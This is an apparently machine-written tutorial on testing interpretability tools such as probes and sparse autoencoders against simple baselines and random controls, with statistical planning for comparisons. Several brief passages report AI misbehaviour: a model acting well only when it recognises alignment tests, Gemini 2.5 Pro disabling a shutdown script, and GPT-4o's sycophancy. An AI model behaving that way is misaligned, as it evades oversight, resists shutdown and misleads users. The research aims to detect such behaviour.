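# Testing whether an interpretability method beats simpler baselines, and reporting when it does not

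## Interpretability methods, simpler alternatives and the benefits claimed

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and looking at them directly explains very little. Researchers therefore build tools that find patterns in the network's internal computations, or that change those computations to see how the output changes. They have proposed using these tools to catch language models that deceive their users, and to find and remove the part of a model that causes a fault.

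Most of these jobs can also be done with a simpler method. Someone can question a model or read its output to find out what it is doing, and can reword the prompt or train the model a little more to change its behavior. The simpler method is the baseline that the interpretability method has to beat. An interpretability method can do far better than chance and still do worse than its baseline, in which case there is little reason to use it.

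### Reading activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each of its activations holds 2,304 numbers. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so an activation can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The text up to and including "bar" is the same in both, so the activations at "bar" are also the same, and only activations at later positions can reflect whether the word means a pub or a rod.

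White-box methods use a model's internals, such as its activations or weights, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

The simplest white-box method is the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collects 113 yes-or-no tasks, one of which is to tell from an athlete's name whether they play basketball. To train a probe for this task, a researcher runs the model on names with known answers (Jimmy Butler yes, Steve Balboni no) and saves the activation x at the last token of each name. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b is high for basketball players and low for everyone else. The fitted w is a direction in activation space, and a new name's score depends on how far its activation lies along that direction.

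A probe needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, which is much of its appeal. It is a separate, shallow network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x accurately while keeping almost all of the coefficients z at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 dictionary entries, called latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. To find out which, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a label. In one SAE for the larger Gemma-2-9B, latent number 12274 responds to mentions of living rooms. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE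 as a set of linear probes without known labels.

### Changing activations

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. A common method adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations x, so that later layers receive x + αd. In 2024, Anthropic increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made a chatbot mention the bridge in every answer. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use this demonstration to introduce SAEs in *Position*.

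Activation patching replaces a model's activations in one run with activations from another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt that stops just before naming the city the Space Needle is in. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle, the probability falls to 0.001. They then rerun the noisy version, copy in activations from the clean run at one token position and a few neighbouring layers, and record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. On this reading, the model stores the fact where the probability recovers strongly.

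Researchers also use patching to look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that they say performs a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, includes the much-studied sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activations of the components outside it with activations from a different sentence, then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's original preference that survives.

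### The plainer tools

A single topic, such as baseball, can illustrate the usual baselines. To get a poem about baseball, one can prompt the model with "Write a poem about baseball" or fine-tune it, which means training it further on responses that mention baseball until it brings up the sport unasked. To find out whether a text is about baseball, one can use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to read a text and score it. A text classifier needs less compute. The simplest kind, a bag-of-words classifier, ignores word order and learns that words like "inning" and "pitcher" tend to appear in texts about baseball.

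Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it is strictly a white-box method, but it is still a fair baseline because it requires no understanding of what the weights do. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, since developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. That is true, but the unfairness doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to write a poem.

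A linear probe can be either the method under test or the simpler baseline. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, they compared an SAE with a linear probe as the baseline, which tested whether breaking activations into latents helps. If the same probe were compared with an LLM judge that reads only the request, the probe would become the method under test, and the comparison would show whether looking at activations helps at all.

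In an online exchange about the Google DeepMind result, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks proposed that a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier and make no use of the direction it found. This classification affects what researchers should conclude when a baseline beats SAEs. If the baseline comes from outside interpretability, Marks argues, the task needed interpretability less than people thought. If it is itself an interpretability technique, most of the credit moves from SAEs to that technique.

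### Five benefits and the questions that test them

Calling a method useful can mean at least five things.

| Benefit claimed | Question that tests it | A plain rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection value | Does it catch more at the same false alarm rate? | An LLM judge reading the same transcripts |
| Early warning | Does it catch it sooner? | The same judge, run after every step |
| Localization | Does it find the right place in the model? | A default layer, or a random choice of components |
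| Causal control | Does acting on it change behaviour as intended, and at what cost? | A prompt, or fine-tuning |
| Scientific insight | Does it tell researchers something true that they did not know? | Reading transcripts and testing guesses with prompts |

The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Assessing detection value requires this rate, because a detector that flags everything catches every bad case.

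A method that detects a failure may not give early warning of it. For example, an AI agent might delete a user's files at the twentieth step of a job. A probe that fires at step five and a judge that reads the finished transcript may catch exactly the same runs, but only the probe leaves time to intervene. So far there is little evidence that interpretability methods provide early warning. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses the episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning.

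A latent that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well either. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents from two Gemma models on whether they fire on the words their direction stands for and whether turning them up makes the model produce those words. Few latents scored high on both. One fired reliably on the word "primary" (0.82 out of a maximum of 1) but had almost no effect on output, and when the researchers turned it up very far, the model repeated "school". Another scored zero on detecting its own words, but at a suitable strength it steered a sentence about a woman in the distance into one about a girl with messy hair. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing latents only by how well they correlate with a behaviour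 is not the best way to steer it.

Patching may well be right about where a model stores a fact, but in one study it did not help in deciding where to edit that fact. This is surprising, because the place where a fact is stored seems the obvious place to change it. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. For each fact they measured how strongly patching pointed to a given layer, and how well an edit to that layer's weights replaced the fact with a false one. At layer 6, the default place for such edits, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the patching result raised that to only 94.8%.

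Control can also be useful when understanding is poor. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a successful example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The Google DeepMind team attributes such successes to a useful but highly incomplete understanding, and adds that SAEs did no better here than ordinary steering.

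A method can provide insight even when it is the worse detector. In the harmful-intent study, the linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were not in its training data. But Smith and colleagues could not tell whether it had learned one concept of harmful intent or a blend of many. Their SAEs were worse detectors, but revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in ending with brackets. The team thinks it could plausibly have found this without SAEs, given more time. Peng and colleagues argue from cases like these that many other methods also work well for detection and steering, which start from a concept already named. They argue that any advantage SAEs have lies in finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

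Simple tools can also provide insight. The Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was working through maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and did not need to look at its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown takes absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

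### From saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

The concern that an interpretability method might add nothing is older than research on chatbots. In the 2010s, researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered for a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging these maps by eye is unreliable, even when a map highlights the bird in an image classified as "bird". An edge detector, which needs neither a trained model nor training data, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

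The researchers proposed two tests of explanation maps. In the first, they replaced the model's weights with random ones, starting from the output end, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a model until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same cannot explain what the model learned. For example, if a model trained on randomly assigned CT scan diagnoses produces the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations don't depend on the diagnoses. Plain gradients, which measure how much the prediction moves when a pixel changes, and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized.

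*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results of the model test vary with the data, and that Guided BackProp passes the test on images built so that one of several objects determines the label.

SAEs brought the problem back on a larger scale. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses to check latents against, so researchers had mostly graded SAEs on substitutes, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that if SAEs advance understanding, they should improve results on some real task. Three comparisons with simple baselines appeared in early 2025: *AxBench* (2025), mainly on steering, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the harmful-intent study at Google DeepMind. SAEs did worse than the baselines on average in all three, and the Google DeepMind team cut back its basic research on them. Arad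 and colleagues have since improved SAE steering two- to threefold by choosing latents better, though prompting still worked much better.

Korznikov and colleagues then applied the 2018 idea to SAEs. They froze part of the SAE at random values, or kept it close to them, trained the rest as usual and compared the result with normal SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored about as well as the normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how closely written labels fit the latents and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behavior. The rest of each restricted SAE still learned from data, so normal SAEs may well find real structure, but high scores on these measures are not enough to show that they do.

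## Choosing baselines and controls

Suppose a bank wants to detect when customers try to use its customer-service chatbot for fraud. An engineer builds a detector that reads the chatbot's activations and correctly classifies 90% of the conversations in a balanced test set. This accuracy alone does not show that the detector is worth having. The wording of the conversations may be enough to identify fraud, in which case a much simpler program would do as well. The detector may also be so flexible that it would score 90% on the activations of an untrained network, in which case the result is no evidence about what the chatbot represents.

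Baselines address the first worry and controls address the second. A control is the same method with one part replaced by something meaningless, such as random labels or random weights.

### Baselines from cheapest to strongest

A bag-of-words classifier trains in seconds on a laptop. If the fraudulent conversations in the bank's test set mention gift cards and the harmless ones mention mortgages, it will find most of the fraud without representing what the customers want. Beating it shows that vocabulary alone is not enough to solve the task. Text length and punctuation are worth adding to the word counts because data sets often differ in these by accident, as in the study by Smith and colleagues, where brackets distinguished the harmful prompts.

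A prompted LLM judge can handle paraphrase and context, and it needs no labelled examples. A detector that beats it has picked up something the judge missed with that prompt, but this may only be a labelling rule that the prompt left out. For example, if a bank counts questions about hiding money from a spouse as fraud, the judge will get these wrong unless its prompt states that rule. The judge should therefore get the same written instructions as the people who labelled the data, and preferably a few examples.

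A language model, often a small one, fine-tuned on the same labelled conversations used to train the detector learns such conventions by itself. If the detector beats the judge but only ties with the fine-tuned model, its advantage over the judge probably came from the labelled examples, and there is no evidence that using activations helped.

The baseline for classifiers built on SAE latents is a linear probe on the raw activations, as in the harmful-intent study. Beating it shows that the latents help. If the bank's detector is itself a linear probe, this comparison does not apply, and the fine-tuned text model becomes the main baseline.

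The last baseline is the method's own pipeline without the interpretability output. Researchers now often have a language model draw conclusions from a tool's output combined with other evidence, and the model might reach much the same conclusions without the tool. If the bank gives a judge both the conversation and a list of active latents, the baseline is the same judge with the conversation alone. Beating this baseline shows that adding the list helped. A stricter baseline gives the judge a list from a different conversation, which keeps the amount of text about the same but makes the list irrelevant.

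The choice among such baselines can determine how large a gain looks. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent predict the yes-or-no decisions of small language models after seeing ten of each model's decisions. The agent was right 79.7% of the time when it also had the output of RelP, a tool that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. That is 14.6 points better than a nearest-neighbour program, which copies the decision from the most similar example and was right 65.1% of the time. It is 4.7 points better than the same agent without RelP (75.0%), and 2.6 points better than a program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples (77.1%).

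### Matching data, queries, compute and effort

An interpretability method and its baseline should get the same labelled examples and the same amount of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues first compared SAE probes with ordinary ones, both used only the last token of each text, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. They then let the SAE probes combine latents from all tokens, and the figure rose to 19.6%. When they built an ordinary probe that could also use all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the SAE probes' wins had come from using more of the text.

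If a method involves questioning the model, the baseline should get the same number of questions, and ideally the same ones. Compute is harder to equalize. A probe reuses activations that the chatbot computes anyway, while a judge has to run a second model on every conversation. The bank can either give both methods the same amount of compute or report how much each one uses alongside its accuracy. It should not compare a probe with the smallest available judge and then conclude that judges are inaccurate.

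Tuning effort is the hardest to match, because researchers tend to spend more time on the method they invented. Zhong and colleagues document the effects of tuning in unusual detail. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve an agent that used interpretability tools. It tried 78 versions in about 25.5 hours, for roughly $600. Early on it tested versions on only four models, and the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next. With a test that noisy, the best score among many versions is mostly due to luck. Claude Code noticed the noise and switched to 40 models.

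The final version scored 82.7% on models that decide whether to buy a car, compared with 74.4% for the original agent without a tool. Part of this difference is unrelated to the models' internals. The improvements included prompting GPT-5.1 to check its proposed rule against every example and to start with a simple rule. Both changes could also have helped the agent without a tool, so a fair baseline would include them.

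You can often recognize a weakly tuned baseline because it loses to an even simpler method that has the same information, fails to fit its own training examples, or scores much higher after an hour of tuning. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from each part of the input, averaged 63.5%, no better than the nearest-neighbour program's 64.3%. On rules that depend on a single fact, it scored 78.3%, while a language model given the same ten examples scored 95.6%. A sensible precaution is to have the baseline tuned by someone who wants it to win.

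### When asking the model would have been enough

An auditor who discovers a model's hidden behaviour by examining its internals has not shown that this access was necessary, because questioning the model might also have revealed the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for an apparent gain from white-box access that better questioning would also have produced. This confounder is hard to rule out in a benchmark such as AuditBench, where agents can question models with hidden behaviours as much as they like. Pando removes it by controlling what the models reveal.

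Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each with its own hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision about whether to buy a car, watch a film or flag a request as a policy violation. Each case has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. One of the simplest models answers yes to every used car and no to every new one.

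A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that play no part in the rule. For example, a model might flag a request because logging is off but cite the user's lack of authorization. The rest learned to give decisions without explanations. Every model had to follow its rule on more than 95% of test cases to enter the benchmark.

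The agent then saw ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule that seemed to fit them, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. Each version of the agent used the same cases and prompts, and received the output of at most one tool:

- Gradients measure how strongly the balance between "yes" and "no" responds to a small change in each word of the input. RelP computes a related score with altered rules for passing the signal back through the network.
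- The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the words that the model would output if it stopped there.
- The SAE tool lists the latents that seem most relevant to the decision, with their written labels.
- Circuit tracing produces a graph of how labelled features influence one another on the way from input to output.

A black-box version started the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because", depending on the model's decision, and let the model finish the sentence. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that each version predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column.

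| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program that knows the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

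The middle column shows the confounder's effect. RelP beat the ten examples alone by 6.4 points. A less careful study could have reported that gain as the benefit of looking inside the model, but letting the model finish a sentence gained 8.8 points.

When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based tools gained roughly 3 to 5 points over the examples alone. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain, with results ranging from 2.3 points worse to 0.5 points better. Each average has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, so RelP's lead is fairly clear for models without explanations, while the lead of plain gradients is less certain. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of selecting SAE latents and reported the best version of each kind of tool, which gave SAEs a slight advantage, but SAEs still did not help.

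RelP was much better at finding the right fields than at predicting decisions. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields, it raised the agent's score from 61.6 to 78.4 for models without explanations. But identifying price as a relevant field does not reveal the cut-off, and a tree with four fields has 15 branching points. With rules that complicated, every method predicted only about 57 to 61% of decisions correctly. RelP helped most when the agent had little other information. With three examples instead of ten, its lead grew to about 10 points.

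The program in the last row of the table makes RelP's gain harder to interpret. It generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the examples and predicts by a vote among the rest. It has an unfair advantage because the kind of rule to look for is built into it. But it uses nothing from inside the model, and with misleading explanations it comes within 0.2 points of RelP. The ten examples evidently contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so RelP may have helped partly by pointing GPT-5.1 to fields that a better analysis of the same examples would have found.

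### Why most of the tools did not help

When the model that buys used cars considered a BMW, the agent could see that RelP gave the highest score to the car's condition (7.85), followed closely by price (6.82). The logit lens showed the word "yes" emerging around the middle layers, but the agent already knew the answer was yes. One of the top SAE latents in the first layer was labelled "code structure and related programming concepts". When Zhong and colleagues kept only latents with car-related labels, many of the remaining ones were about BMWs and vehicle safety. Such latents respond to the subject of the text and are active whether or not the brand affects the decision.

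Zhong and colleagues measured what explained the variation in the scores each tool gave to different fields across 80 car-buying models. For RelP, 55.5% of the variation depended on whether the field was part of the hidden rule, and only 3.4% on which field it was. For the logit lens, the figures were 2.3% and 46.8%. They conclude that gradient methods track how the model makes its decision, while the other tools mostly track what the input is about.

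Another possible explanation for the SAE result is that the SAEs, which were trained on Gemma before fine-tuning, had no latents for the new rules. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data to keep the activations closer to those the SAEs had learned from, but the SAE tool still stayed close to the baseline. SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models might do better.

### How much information a gain requires

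Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can add. Let X be a new case and Y the model's decision on it. D stands for the examples, V for the model's explanation and W for the tool's output. Then

gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The gain is the increase in the best achievable accuracy. I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin flip carries about 0.693 nats.

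The proof starts with someone who thinks the answer is yes with probability p. Their best strategy is to guess the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Learning W changes p to q, so accuracy cannot rise by more than the average of |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far a given amount of information can move a probability. The average change is at most √(I/2).

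For a gain of 5 percentage points, the formula requires 0.05 ≤ √(I/2), so I must be at least 0.005 nats, which is less than 1% of the information in a coin flip. A gain of 10 points needs at least 0.02 nats, and a gain of 20 points at least 0.08. These amounts are small, so the bound rarely rules anything out in practice. It is mainly useful when I is zero, because a tool that adds no information beyond the examples and the explanation cannot raise the best achievable accuracy.

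A tool can also supply information without improving accuracy. Suppose someone assigns yes a probability of 0.7, and the tool moves this to 0.6 half the time and to 0.8 the other half. The tool has supplied about 0.024 nats, almost five times the amount in the example above, but the best guess is still yes in every case, so accuracy stays at 70%.

The bound also applies to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. A measured gain of 5 points therefore doesn't prove that the tool supplied 0.005 nats of new information, because the tool may have helped GPT-5.1 use information it already had. This hardly matters to someone who just wants better predictions, but it does matter for the claim that the information was available only inside the model.

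### What small models and planted rules leave untested

Planted rules give Pando a known right answer, which real audits lack. But the setting is narrow. The models have about 2 billion parameters, and every fact that matters appears by name in the input, which suits tools that score input words. A model in real use might act on a goal that its input never mentions. A list of important input words may not reveal that goal, but an SAE latent for it might, so the success of gradients and the failure of SAEs on Pando may not carry over to real audits.

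Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in harder ones. This is plausible for tools meant to find the cause of a decision, but less convincing for SAEs if they are best at finding abstract concepts, since Pando's rules contain none.

The main comparison also never gave the agent both the model's explanation and a tool's output, a combination that an auditor would try. The results therefore don't show whether RelP adds anything to a true explanation or helps an auditor notice a false one. And the agent had to work from ten random cases, while a human auditor could choose the next case to test a suspicion, for example by changing only the price of a car.

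### Controls with random labels

Pando's baselines test whether a tool helps with a prediction, but researchers need controls to test whether a high score means what they think it means.

One kind of control changes the labels. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights, one for each number in an activation. With fewer training examples than that, the probe can almost always fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect training score is therefore worthless as evidence, so researchers test probes on new examples.

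When the same words recur in the data, a probe that seems to recognize nouns may have memorized that "table" and "river" carry the label "noun". In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have scored well by memorizing words.

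A simpler control is to shuffle the labels across examples and repeat the whole analysis. In a balanced yes-or-no task, accuracy on new examples should then be about 50%. If it is reliably higher, information about the test labels has leaked into the procedure. For example, a researcher who tries all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and reports the one with the highest test accuracy will tend to score above 50% even with shuffled labels.

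### Controls with untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. The researcher gives the network random weights, runs the complete interpretability method on it and repeats this B times. If k of these random networks score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

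p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this with 100 networks with random weights on three probing tasks. In the first, probes on BERT, an older language model, had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend. In the second task, probes had to identify parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers beat probes on the random networks.

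The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Others had used success at this task as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers kept the word embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but the embeddings already contained much of the location information.

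Random networks do so well because they lose little of their input. Different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn to pick out "terrible". A probe that fails the test therefore gives no evidence that training put the information in a layer, though the layer may still contain it.

If a probe on an untrained network also reached 90%, the bank could still use its fraud detector, because it would catch just as much fraud. But the bank could no longer cite the detector as evidence that the chatbot recognizes fraud, and the bank should reconsider the bag-of-words classifier.

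Besides fully random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing a single block of layers, using a partly trained network, or rotating the activations at random. Each control suits a different claim. A random rotation, for example, mixes all the numbers in an activation but preserves the distances between activations. A claim that one particular number represents fraud should fail after such a rotation. The rotation is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe, because a probe trained afresh on the rotated activations would score the same as before.

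SAEs have the same problem as probes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found apparently interpretable latents in networks with random weights. A latent with a convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept in the label.

### Controls with random SAEs

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomize the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for one common type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. For the frozen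 decoder and encoder, each column uses the better of two ways of drawing the random values.

| SAE | Share of variation in activations reproduced | Accuracy of the best single latent as a classifier | Score for targeted edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

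Korznikov and colleagues report near-ties with the trained SAE on classification and editing, but no single restricted SAE comes close on both. The SAE with random directions classifies almost as well as the trained one but is much worse at editing, while the SAE with nearly random directions edits almost as well but is much worse at classification.

The version that does best overall is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a learned part of about 0.31, and the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

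The editing scores also need a reference point. In this test, an edit should change one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of success on these two counts. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first count and succeed completely on the second. The SAE with random directions, at 0.56, is therefore barely better than doing nothing. At layer 19, all versions, including the fully trained SAE, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, apparently because none of them could make the edit.

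Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAEs reproduced activations significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better classifiers in 21 of 30 and significantly better editors in 20. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons are not enough to show that the SAEs are equally good.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of a few directions from a known list of 3,200. Some directions occurred far more often than others. Four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. A researcher who measured only how well the SAEs reproduced activations would not have known that they had missed most of the directions.

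Training time limits how often researchers can run such controls. Retraining a linear probe takes seconds, so running 100 random versions is practical. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so 20 random versions would take about ten days on the same hardware.

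## Planning the comparison: how large a gain matters and how much data shows it

Suppose the bank wants to test whether its LLM judge recognizes fraud more accurately with a list of active SAE latents than without one.

The bank should make most of its choices before anyone sees a result. Afterwards, an engineer who wants the list to work can nearly always find a measure, a cut-off or a group of conversations that favours it, often without realising they are doing so.

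### The smallest worthwhile gain

The bank needs one primary measure for deciding whether the list has worked. Here it is accuracy, the share of conversations that the judge classifies correctly. Accuracy is a sensible choice only if missed frauds and false alarms are about equally harmful and fraud is as common in the test set as in the conversations the judge will classify in use.

The bank also has to decide how large a gain would justify the expense. Say the judge handles 10,000 conversations a month and each mistake costs $15 to fix. One percentage point of accuracy then means 100 fewer mistakes and saves $1,500 a month. If computing the latents costs $3,000 a month, the smallest worthwhile gain is 2 points, where the list breaks even.

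Medical researchers often set the smallest difference that matters by asking patients whether they feel better instead. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100 mm line. The smallest difference that matters is 9 mm, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better rather than the same.

For a scientific claim, the threshold can come from the theory under test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle and might work by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to fall by about 0.3 units to halve the force, so a study that rules out changes larger than 0.1 is good evidence against acidity as the explanation. A researcher who claims that a latent drives a model's refusals can likewise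 ask how far refusals should fall when the latent is removed.

If neither costs nor theory supplies a threshold, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough data to detect. The bank should not do this, because a smaller test set would then let it dismiss larger gains.

### Comparing both methods on the same conversations

Both versions of the judge should classify the same test conversations. Suppose there are 500. The judge alone gets 440 right, and the judge with the list gets 448 right, a gain of 1.6 points. Both are right about 424 conversations and both are wrong about 36, so the difference comes from the other 40. The judge with the list is right about 24 of these, and the judge alone is right about 16.

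To see how precise this estimate is, give each conversation a score of +1 if only the judge with the list is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average score. If b conversations score +1 and c score −1 out of n, then

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error, here 1.26 points, measures how much the gain would typically vary from one test set of this size to another. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured gain, from −0.5 to 3.7 points.

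If the bank ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of conversations, the interval would be ±3.3 points instead of ±2.1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing free, because language models tend to do badly on the same questions. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for two classifiers on the same items, also uses only the disagreements, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*.

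### Four possible outcomes

The interval includes zero, so a conventional test would show no significant gain. Researchers often report such results as "no effect". Lakens found that phrase in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of the articles based it on a non-significant result. But the bank's interval also includes gains well above 2 points, so the bank would be wrong to conclude that the list is useless.

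Equivalence testing starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the smallest one that matters, rather than that there is no effect, and checks whether the data contradict this. Pharmaceutical researchers use it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual procedure runs a test in each direction at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies between a lower and an upper limit. The bank needs only the upper limit, because it also wouldn't pay for a list that makes the judge worse.

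Comparing the 90% interval with both zero and 2 points gives four outcomes.

| Conversations | Only the judge with the list is right | Only the baseline is right | Gain in points (90% interval) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 280 | 120 | 3.2 (2.5 to 3.9) | Worthwhile gain |
| 5,000 | 240 | 160 | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.3) | Real, but possibly too small |
| 5,000 | 210 | 190 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) | Negative |
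| 500 | 24 | 16 | 1.6 (−0.5 to 3.7) | Inconclusive |

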